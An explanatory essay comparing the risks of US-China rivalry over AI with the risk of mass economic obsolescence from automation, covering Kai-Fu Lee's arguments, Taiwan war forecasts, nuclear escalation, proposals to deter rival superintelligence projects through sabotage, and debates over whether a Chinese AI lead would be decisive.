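# Rivalry with China and the economic obsolescence of people: how the two risks compare

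## What the two risks are and how they came to be compared

Great-power rivalry is competition between the strongest states, here the United States and China, for military, economic and technological advantage. Economic obsolescence is a condition in which most people cannot earn a living by working because machines do the same work for less. Artificial intelligence (AI) connects the two because both governments treat it as a source of national power, while companies in both countries are building it to do work that people are now paid to do. The technology investor Kai-Fu Lee discussed the two fears together in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and people have continued to ask which deserves more attention. During the 2026 American midterm elections, Zhou (2026), in *The Economic Singularity*, thought that the complaint in many states had shifted from China taking jobs to AI taking them, though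 this was one newsletter writer's impression, not a poll.

Both fears grow with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary somewhat, and forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. Zhou notes that some people in the industry believe it is imminent or already here. A state that had AGI to itself might gain a large advantage over every other state, and an employer who could rent it would have little reason to pay people for office work. Both risks could arise before AGI, however, because states can fight and employers can automate with much less capable AI.

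### War, domination and racing

Rivalry can do three kinds of harm. The most obvious is war. The second is domination, where one state gains so large an advantage that it can dictate terms to the other, even without a war. The third is the damage that racing does even if the two states never fight and neither becomes dominant.

In a race dynamic, each side moves faster than it would like because it fears the other will get ahead. Suppose both governments would prefer to test a new system for another year before using it. Each knows that it will fall behind if it waits and the other does not, so both skip the extra testing and neither gains on the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this with the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, in which each side served its own short-term interest and both ended up worse off.

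How hard such a race is to stop depends on what each side would do if it could trust the other to wait. If it would still rush to take the lead, promises would do little, and an agreement would need inspections and penalties. If it would wait too, only fear keeps the race going, and reassurance might end it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some reason to think that fear matters here. It finds that China is not obviously behaving in public as if it wanted to be first to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but that talk of a race could draw China into one. The public evidence is limited, however, because a state racing in secret would look much the same.

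A small commercial case shows how racing can compromise safety. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) raises the same concern that a race between states will reward cutting corners on safety, and adds that such a race may make conflict more likely.

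People who fear domination want their own country to hurry, while people who fear racing want it to slow down, so treating the three harms as one hides a disagreement. The harms also worsen one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act for the United States, China and others. Near the end of a game, states that had fallen behind often undid careful safety work by starting a conflict. They wanted to prevent the leader's permanent hegemony, a form of lock-in, which means an outcome that is very hard to reverse. Players lose nothing real by starting a war, so the games are weak evidence about governments, but they are better evidence that fear of domination gives a losing side a coherent reason to attack.

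### Obsolescence, and what it is not

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to machines. It leads to economic obsolescence only if no comparable work replaces those jobs. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) cites a McKinsey Global Institute projection that the American economy will lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven displaced workers would have a smooth path to a new job. In this projection, displacement would hurt many people, but the country would still have more jobs than before.

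Inequality is also a separate matter. It can widen even when everybody has a job, and if the state shared out the income, it could be slight in a country where hardly anybody works. Economists watch the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. A falling labour share is a warning, but wages can shrink as a share of a growing economy and still be enough to live on.

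Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the economy, the state and the future, whether or not their incomes fall. A dictatorship with full employment has disempowered its people without making them obsolete. Many writers suspect that obsolescence would lead to disempowerment, because people whose work is not needed have little they can withhold as leverage. This causal claim needs evidence, so the definition of obsolescence should not assume it.

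Three awkward cases test these definitions.

In the first case, American companies build the best systems, China accepts American terms without a fight, and American employers then replace most of their staff. Americans suffer great harm from obsolescence but none from rivalry. If Chinese employers buy the same machines, Chinese workers suffer both obsolescence and American domination. Winning the race determines who owns the machines, which affects who can afford to support the unemployed, but it does not restore anyone's wages.

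A population that lives on government payments is also obsolete by this definition, even if nobody in it is poor. Lee would not find this too harsh, though some readers will. In WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), he favoured taxing the very rich but opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because many people find the meaning of their lives in work. He added that people might think differently in 30, 50 or 80 years. So the harm depends partly on attitudes that can change and partly on whether recipients keep enough political power to stop somebody cutting the payments, and income figures don't measure either.

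A war fought mostly by machines is the hardest case to place under one risk or the other. Ryan Hass and Zach Balin of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, say both countries are investing heavily in machines that make military decisions with minimal human involvement. They warn that a clash in the South China Sea could escalate before people had time to step in. Even a reluctant country might build such weapons. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. The damage from such a war belongs under rivalry, because an enemy inflicts it, and even a war with few deaths could end in domination. But a government that can fight without soldiers has also lost one of its reasons to keep its people content. The war therefore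 counts under both risks, and anyone adding them up has to avoid counting it twice.

### Kai-Fu Lee's two claims

Lee had run Google's business in China before founding Sinovation Ventures, which invests in Chinese technology companies, so he knew the industry well and had money in it. His book came out in September 2018, when talk of a race was spreading fast. In 2017, China had published a plan to become a global leader in AI by 2030. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their review of the book for *Foreign Affairs*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding counted fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote.

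Much of *AI Superpowers* is about that race. Lee thought AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of application, in which China's data and tireless entrepreneurs would count for more than America's elite researchers, and he expected China to catch up with America or overtake it. But he wrote that the contest between the two countries matters far less than the job losses and inequality AI will bring to both, which he called the "real AI crisis".

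His case for it, as Zwetsloot and colleagues summarise it, was that information technology affects workers differently from the power loom. Power looms created work for unskilled people by turning skilled weaving into simple tasks, whereas information technology has mostly made skilled people more productive and replaced their assistants, as e-mail and word processors did with secretaries. He added that software spreads faster than steam engines did, because copying it is instant. He also argued that the best AI companies tend towards monopoly, because more users bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Income then moves from workers to a few firms. Lee feared that the unemployment and inequality would end in social disorder and political collapse.

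In 2018 Lee expected machines to be technically capable of doing 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs within ten to twenty years, though he did not take this to mean that as many people would be out of work. He had in mind systems good at recognising patterns, which would take over routine tasks and leave strategy, creative work and care to people. He was not relying on AGI, which, in a passage quoted by the website AI and Faith, he placed many decades or even centuries away. In December 2026 he told a conference that his 2019 forecast of 40 per cent of the world's jobs within 15 years was very conservative. Ganglani reports that he now lists analysis, brainstorming and strategy among the work most at risk. This is a large change in the kind of job he expects machines to take, and it weakens his earlier advice about which work would be safe for people. It does not show that the jobs have gone,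 and the 15-year period runs until 2034.

Lee's example of autonomous trucks shows the difficulty in his position. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about the book, he pointed out that China was building roads to suit autonomous trucks while American truckers were asking President Trump to forbid testing on highways. If the United States were ahead and slowed down to protect its drivers, Chinese companies would go on testing, use the data to improve their trucks, and catch up. China would eventually export the trucks to the rest of the world, and the United States would have to accept automation anyway. Lee had made the general point earlier that year in MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won't destroy jobs* (2018), where he wrote that the rivalry between the two countries guarantees that AI will arrive.

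The two claims are in tension. If job loss is the real crisis, governments should stop worrying about who wins. But if a country that slows automation loses its lead and gets the automation anyway, then a government that slowed down to protect jobs would end up worse off because of the rivalry. Rivalry is then part of why the crisis is hard to prevent, so it cannot be quite right to call it a distraction.

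Lee wanted to tax the winners from AI, retrain people and move them into work that depends on human warmth, all without slowing AI down. But taxing the winners works best for the country where they live. Lee conceded in 2026 that poor countries would be in a tough position because they probably will not have AI tycoons to tax. If America bought its self-driving trucks from China, it would have a milder form of the same problem, because its drivers would lose their jobs while much of the profit went to Shenzhen. So even somebody who cares only about displaced workers has a reason to care which country leads the industry.

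The truck example is also weaker than it looks, because Lee does not say what would force the United States to give in. Trucks carry freight on domestic roads, and a government can keep foreign trucks out. It cannot so easily stop a foreign factory from underselling domestic ones in export markets. Refusing would make freight more expensive, which would burden American manufacturers year after year, but that pressure is slower and leaves more room for political choice than Lee's sequence suggests. He also says that companies will automate because their competitors do, a pressure that has nothing to do with China. If that is right, a lasting peace between the United States and China would leave most of the job problem in place.

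Readers mostly focused on the race with China. Zwetsloot and colleagues admired the chapters on work, but they thought Lee exaggerated China's strengths and that his plea against arms-race thinking came too late in a book with that title. They cited a headline in *The Economist* that reduced his thesis to a prediction that China would win.

### What any comparison has to handle

An obvious difference is that only rivalry has an opponent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish harms caused by someone's malice or carelessness from structural harms, which arise from incentives, so correcting any one person's behaviour would barely reduce the danger. They class the displacement of labour as a structural risk. It happens because employers each make purchases that save them money, without any enemy planning it. By contrast, others can deter or bargain with a government bent on domination. But rivalry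 also has structural dangers, including racing and wars that begin from mutual fear.

Having an opponent also seems to affect what officials focus on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a column in which reporters describe private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials did raise job losses, but by the reporters' account they judged every move by whether it kept China from getting ahead. That puts rivalry with China above job losses, the ranking Lee had rejected.

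The two risks also have different victims. War harms both sides and often bystanders. Domination harms the losing side, while the winner may gain. Obsolescence divides workers from owners within each country. Hass and Balin expect the United States and China to be among the first to feel the disruption, but third countries may do worst. Fortune (2018), reviewing Lee's book, highlighted his warning that the gap between the two leaders would look trivial compared with the gap between them and all other countries. Those other countries could lose work to foreign machines without having the companies whose profits might pay for a remedy.

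Timing matters because the two risks build up differently. A war over an island or a collision at sea could start in any year, whatever the state of AI. Obsolescence would arrive occupation by occupation and at different speeds. In early 2018, Lee estimated that drivers would become obsolete in about 10 years in China and 15 to 20 in the United States. The timing of the danger from rivalry is also disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the danger lies in the race to AGI itself or in the period before AGI, when neither side can be sure what the other has.

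It is harder to say how far people could undo the harm. Deaths are permanent, though countries have recovered from terrible wars. Domination might last a few decades or become permanent. Displacement is reversible for someone who finds another job. Obsolescence seems reversible in principle, since a legislature could tax machines or share out the income they produce, but only while ordinary people can still make a legislature act. Whether it is permanent therefore depends on whether disempowerment follows.

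Finally, the comparison depends on whose point of view one takes. An American official may reasonably count a Chinese lead as a loss, and a Chinese official may count it as a gain. Someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere has to ask how differently the two states would use their power. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that years of running the game made its researchers more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially one with an agreement that left Western states their autonomy. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they judged such an outcome far better than a global catastrophe. Their comparison leaves out a Chinese victory without such an agreement, which is the outcome that advocates of racing fear most. On obsolescence, the national and impartial views are closer.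 *China on AI Job Loss*, by Stephen G., reports that at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a spokesperson for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek warned that freeing people from work altogether would shake society to its core, a worry that a truck driver in Ohio might well share.

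## How likely and how destructive a war between the United States and China would be

Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, a profile for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, starts from the record of the past 500 years, in which the great powers have fought one another about twice a century. That rate implies roughly a 2 per cent chance that such a war starts in any given year.

The chance of war over several decades is 100 per cent minus the chance that every year stays peaceful. Multiplying the yearly chance of 2 per cent by the number of years would be wrong, since the answer would reach 100 per cent after 50 years. If the chance of war in a year is 0.02, the chance of peace is 0.98, and the chance of two peaceful years in a row is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. The chance of 80 peaceful years is 0.98 to the power of 80, or about 0.20, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of at least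 one war. For the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, the same method gives 38 per cent.

This treats every year as equally dangerous, which may be wrong. Clare counts about 80 years without a war between great powers, and a constant risk of 2 per cent a year would give only a one-in-five chance of that. So the risk has probably fallen, although luck could also explain the long peace. Clare lowers the historical rate to allow for the long peace and estimates a 45 per cent chance of a major great-power war between 2023 and 2100, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

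Clare's overall estimate, which also draws on forecasts, is a one-in-three chance of some kind of war between great powers before 2050. In 2021 he also estimated one in three in Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, written for donors, but for a war at least as large as World War II in the next 100 years. Spread evenly over each period, the newer estimate is about 1.5 per cent a year and the 2021 estimate about 0.4 per cent. The 2021 estimate combines three models: the historical rate, a statistical model in which most wars are small and a few are enormous, and a model in which the risk dropped after 1945. Clare weighted them by his own judgement, so the estimate is partly subjective.

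### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

Both estimates include wars involving Russia or India. For the United States and China alone, 80,000 Hours cites a pooled forecast from June 2023 of a 17 per cent chance of war before 2035. Later forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, have been lower. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* stood at 9 per cent in December 2024, with 433 forecasters. *US-China war before 2035?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at about 5 per cent in November 2025, with only 22 forecasters. That month, a page posted by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) showed a 15 per cent chance of war before 2050.

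A war would most likely start over Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims and the United States arms. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 10 per cent chance of an invasion by 2028 (casens, 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). Around July, the Metaculus forecasts had been 20 per cent for 2028 and 41 per cent for 2035. Forecasters thought a full blockade was more likely, at 40 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2035.

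These forecasts do not fit together well. In October 2024, Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) showed a 65 per cent chance that American forces would respond. Multiplying that by the 41 per cent chance of an invasion gives about a 27 per cent chance of American forces fighting over Taiwan by 2035. That is three times the 9 per cent chance that forecasters gave for a war between the two countries. The questions had different forecasters and dates, and a limited American response might not count as a war. Even so, the gap is too large to put much trust in any single figure.

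Forecasters give much lower probabilities over short periods. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a consensus in November 2025 of a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the next six months. If that six-month risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 18 per cent. This forecast is consistent with the higher ones for 2035 only if the risk rises.

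Expert surveys sound more alarming, but they don't measure the probability of a war. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks several hundred specialists each year whether China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. In its *Welcome to 2033*, 70 per cent agreed, though only 12 per cent strongly. Agreement fell to 50 per cent a year later, rose to 65 per cent in *Welcome to 2035*, and returned to 70 per cent in the latest survey, as Semafor reported. But if every expert thought an invasion 55 per cent likely, all of them might agree that it was coming. The share who agree also seems to swing with the news.

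American officials have become less worried about the next year or two. They have long believed that President Xi Jinping told his military to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, an order China has never publicly confirmed. Army Times (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Pentagon still said China was preparing to be able to win a fight over Taiwan by 2027. By March 2026, the intelligence agencies had concluded that China did not plan to invade that year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their view that Chinese officials see a "high risk of failure" in a landing.

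An October Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), gives two main reasons why US officials think an invasion that year is unlikely. Xi's anti-corruption purge has set back military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) wins again, the officials think Beijing may consider force more seriously.

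The DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts in Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely. So the danger seems to have moved to 2028 and later, and may not have shrunk. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, is more optimistic and doubts that China will attack in 2028 or perhaps even 2029. It thinks China may be losing both the ability and the urgency to attack, citing upheaval in the military leadership and developments in Taiwan's domestic politics.

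### What the fighting would cost

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, reports on a war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 two dozen times. The invasion failed in most runs, but every side suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and about 3,200 of its troops were dead after three weeks. China lost about 10,000 troops and 138 major ships. The main scenario assumed that Taiwan resisted, that American forces joined in quickly and that they could use bases in Japan. Players could not use nuclear weapons, so the estimates cover only a conventional war.

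The economic damage would spread much further. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about 10 trillion dollars, or 10 per cent of world output, and that a blockade without a war would cost about half as much. Much of the loss would come from a shortage of computer chips. *Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, puts Taiwan's share of advanced chip manufacturing at about 70 per cent.

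The death toll in that game is somewhat higher than that of a typical war. In a dataset of 95 wars since 1816 that 80,000 Hours uses, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle. The average was 334,000 because a few wars were much larger than the rest. World War II alone killed almost 17 million in battle. Expected harm therefore depends mostly on how likely a war is to grow, and leaders have been bad at judging that in advance.

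The most obvious way this war could escalate is by becoming nuclear. McGuire and Ottinger imagine American forces bombing Chinese anti-ship missiles to protect American carriers and destroying some nuclear missiles by mistake. In their scenario, China puts its remaining nuclear forces on alert, and the United States mistakes the alert for preparation to attack and fires first. Neither side wants a nuclear war, and each sees its own actions as defensive.

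One estimate of the chance of nuclear war over Taiwan is 0.9 per cent. It is the product of a 37 per cent chance that China invades within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that the United States joins the war, and a 5 per cent chance that the fighting then becomes nuclear. The 37 per cent comes from forecasters, but McGuire thinks 25 per cent is more likely to be right, which would lower the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. The 5 per cent is McGuire's own guess. He forecasts conflicts as a hobby, with some success, and claims no expertise.

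He supports a low figure by pointing out that nuclear states have often accepted defeat without using the bomb, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. He also expects the two sides to work out limits within days, as happened over Ukraine. But accidents are common in war, and a Chinese leader might see defeat as the end of his rule even if China itself were safe.

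Other forecasters are more pessimistic. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be nuclear conflict* showed a 4 per cent chance of nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan by 2035. Combined with the previous month's 9 per cent chance of a US-China war, that implies nearly half of such wars would go nuclear. It is hard to believe both numbers, and McGuire at least gives reasons for the 5 per cent estimate.

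### Catastrophe and extinction

A nuclear war between the two countries could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive. Extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation would be worse, because it would also deny every later generation the chance of a good life. McGuire and Ottinger cite forecasts of a 4 to 8 per cent chance that a nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk of nuclear weapons causing extinction or some other permanent disaster at around 0.01 per cent over the next 100 years. Comparing these estimates suggests that fewer than one in 400 nuclear wars of that scale would cause a permanent disaster, though the estimates come from different people.

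According to 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model, based on the history of war, puts the chance that any one war kills everybody at 1 in 3,300 or more. If there were 50 wars over the next century, the total risk would be about 1.5 per cent.

Clare thinks that estimate is too high. An extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times larger than World War II, far larger than any war in the data, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop long before then. But the estimate could also be too low, because the model counts only soldiers and much of its data comes from an age of cannons and horses. As a check, he adds up small guesses for nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, conventional war and weapons not yet invented, and gets 0.025 per cent. His final range for an extinction-level war this century is 0.025 to 1 per cent. He raises it to 0.05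 to 2 per cent to include wars that ruin the long-term future in other ways, such as by leaving a tyranny in charge.

The top of that range is 40 times the bottom, and the range covers wars between any countries. The share from a war between the United States and China must be smaller, though nobody can say by how much. For someone worried mainly about people alive today, the nuclear forecasts matter more, and so does conventional war, which is far more likely.

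Hostility could also do lasting harm without any fighting. Founders Pledge attributes most of the long-term risk from rivalry to failed cooperation and dangerous new technology. McGuire and Ottinger assume that an invasion would damage cooperation between the United States and China, and they add 0.6 percentage points to the risk of an AI or biological catastrophe as a result. They acknowledge that they made up the inputs, so the figure mainly illustrates how the effect could matter.

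### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

AI could give one of the two governments a new reason to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a project to build superintelligence would threaten rival states whether or not its builders kept control of the system. An uncontrolled system could endanger every country, while a controlled one could help its builders invent weapons that no rival could counter.

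They describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy another country's infrastructure with a cyberattack, but the victim would still have working nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those missiles, perhaps by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that carry them or by shooting the missiles down after launch, and the victim would have to accept whatever terms it was given.

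A government that foresees this has a reason to wreck the project early. It could hack the computers so that training quietly goes wrong, or bomb the data centres. If both governments know this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance, because it would spend a fortune on something the other would ruin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to be clear about how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

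The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, but a saboteur must act before the harm occurs, based on a guess about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and buildings, but they may overlook a better algorithm that needs fewer of them. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

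Sabotage might also fail, or delay the project by only a few months if the builders had copies and spare computers elsewhere. And the victim might retaliate. Putting data centres in remote places would reduce the deaths from a strike, which should make a wider war less likely, but it would also make the strike easier to order. So the threat of sabotage could restrain both governments for years and then cause a war. It looks more useful as a warning that racing for dominance is dangerous than as a system to rely on.

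### Whether Beijing would see a closing window

The threat of sabotage has another weakness, because sabotage may achieve more today than next year. Suppose Chinese leaders thought there was a 30 per cent chance of American domination if they did nothing, and that sabotage would cut it to 15 per cent but create a 10 per cent chance of war. Sabotage would make sense if they thought domination at least two-thirds as bad as war. Now suppose they wait until the Americans have protected their data centres, and sabotage would reduce the chance of domination by only 3 percentage points, with the same risk of war. It would then make sense only if they thought domination more than three times as bad as war. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why a government that was going to attack at all would want to do it early.

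Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for considering an attack on a rival before it becomes much stronger. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. Governments do consider such attacks, but they have also held back, even when the rival was developing the atomic bomb.

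An American lead in AI would also shift the motive to hurry from the United States to China. The usual worry, which 80,000 Hours sets out, is that China's economy is growing faster than America's, so a bargain that seems fair today will seem outdated in 20 years. That gives the United States a reason to settle matters soon. If AI seemed likely to put the United States far ahead, China would expect to bargain from a weaker position later. It could also respond without attacking American territory, since a blockade of Taiwan would cut off many of the chips that American AI depends on.

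For any of this to happen, Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is near and that being second would be intolerable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found little sign of this in their public behaviour. They also appear willing to wait for an election in Taiwan, which suggests that they do not yet think they are short of time. American politicians who promise a permanent lead could help change their minds, particularly if Chinese leaders expected that lead to result in American domination.

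### The case that deterrence and trade will keep the peace

The simplest reason to expect peace is that each country could destroy the other. Another is that a war would disrupt much of world trade, which has grown enormously, with the value of exports rising almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that many observers overstate the danger and that talk of a 2027 invasion causes needless panic. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, says Beijing has not invaded Taiwan partly because it could not and partly because it did not want to. If he is right, a stronger Chinese navy would remove only one of these obstacles.

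These are good reasons to expect a lower risk than the 2 per cent a year in the historical record, but they apply less to accidents. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane on a routine Arctic flight strayed into Soviet airspace because its pilot made a navigation error. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off in response. The pilot found his way out in time. Both governments badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but that would not have helped much if the fighters had met.

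Trade is a limited deterrent for a different reason. A war would make most people in both countries poorer, but the leaders who decide whether to fight would not bear most of that loss, and some might gain status or a place in history. Clare also points to motives that money does not easily outweigh. Chinese leaders see Taiwan as a matter of territorial integrity and past injustice, while American leaders worry about their country's reputation for defending its friends.

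Nuclear deterrence probably makes war rarer but makes the worst war far deadlier, and Clare cannot say which effect is larger. Deterrence also depends on each side knowing that some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. If AI made missile submarines easy to find, the best reason to think the danger has fallen since 1945 would be much weaker.

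## Whether a Chinese lead in AI would be a catastrophe

Many American leaders fear that China could come to dominate other countries without a war, by building better AI. Elgan (2026), in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". President Trump said that month that "whoever wins AI wins". If they are right, every other problem with AI, including the loss of jobs, comes second. Their conclusion depends on three premises:

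1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive military and economic power.
2. China could take the lead.
3. A world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be far worse than one led by democracies, and very hard to reverse.

The argument holds only if all three steps are true. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5%.

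### The case for fearing it

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, makes the case most fully in *2028* (2026). The paper describes two ways the world could look in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In its preferred scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their computers and set the rules for AI.

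In the other scenario, the United States leaves the gaps in its controls open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than America does, in both its economy and its armed forces. Its hackers get further into foreign power and communications networks, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. Anthropic thinks this near-equality would be dangerous even without a Chinese lead, partly because a close race would push companies on both sides to skip safety work.

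*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a stronger claim about power. He imagines AI equal to a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. He writes that a nation three years behind such a rival could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. The comparison illustrates what a large gap might mean, and he gives no basis for the three-year figure.

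Anthropic would gain from much of what it recommends, because it competes with Chinese companies that sell similar models for less. Its paper lists four fronts in the competition: the ability of the models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and "resilience", which means keeping a country politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic calls resilience a critical advantage but says almost nothing about it. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a country could have the best models and still do badly because it had neglected the people who lost their jobs to AI.

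### What a country would be leading in

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading in AI" means. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Different countries could lead in robots, energy and cyber defence. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, and that Amodei does not address whether it would.

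Drones are a good test because Amodei himself warns, in a later essay that Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects could dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones". But somebody still has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the units and get everything to the battlefield. Suppose American software lets 60 per cent of drones hit their targets and Chinese software only 40 per cent. If the United States can launch 1,000 drones a day and China 3,000, China makes 1,200 hits a day to America's 600, despite its worse software.

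Those numbers are invented, but China's industrial strength is real. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports Stanford University's finding that China leads the world in deploying robots. So an American lead in models might bring little advantage in a drone war. A Chinese lead would be more worrying, because China also has the factories.

Hacking is different because software does not have to be manufactured. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine several of them into a working break-in. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A hostile government that had such a model first could have kept the bugs secret and used them. A six-month lead would give it that long to break into systems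 whose owners did not know what to repair, and any hidden access it planted could remain after the lead ended.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding answers Anthropic point by point in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He concedes that Chinese law might require a company to report security weaknesses it finds to the government, though he considers the rules ambiguous. He is less sure that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and he notes that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly well protected. Still, hacking is the best example of a small lead in models turning quickly into power.

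Even a very successful cyberattack would bring only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, because the victim would still have its nuclear missiles. Amodei's comparison to swordsmen leaves out nuclear weapons, which both China and the United States have. A lead in AI would be decisive in the strongest sense only if it made those weapons useless, which is much harder than winning a drone war.

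Ding's main disagreement with Anthropic is about speed. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", and cites the short development cycles in the war in Ukraine. Ding has studied more than ten technologies with wide uses and found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them. Electricity, for example, changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes that China is unusually good at absorbing new technologies. Chinese businesses as a whole use cloud computing at half the American rate.

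Decades is a sensible starting estimate, but none of the earlier technologies could help redesign the organisations adopting it. ChinAI allows that self-improving AI might spread faster, then gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The example shows that people had to change how they worked, but it is weak evidence of how long an army would need. Beijing is also trying hard to speed up adoption through "AI Plus", a national programme to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government, which Kyle Chan described to a congressional committee. Still, if Ding is even roughly right, a lead of a year or two in models could disappear before anyone had used it to build a better army.

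### How far behind China is

On broad tests of ability, Chinese models are months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours in late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months.

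These estimates compare models' public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A seven-month gap means only that America was at China's present level seven months ago. China may need more or less time than that to reach America's present level.

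How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends heavily on the choice of tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) included some non-public tests, which a company cannot prepare for, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The American government has a stake in the answer, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

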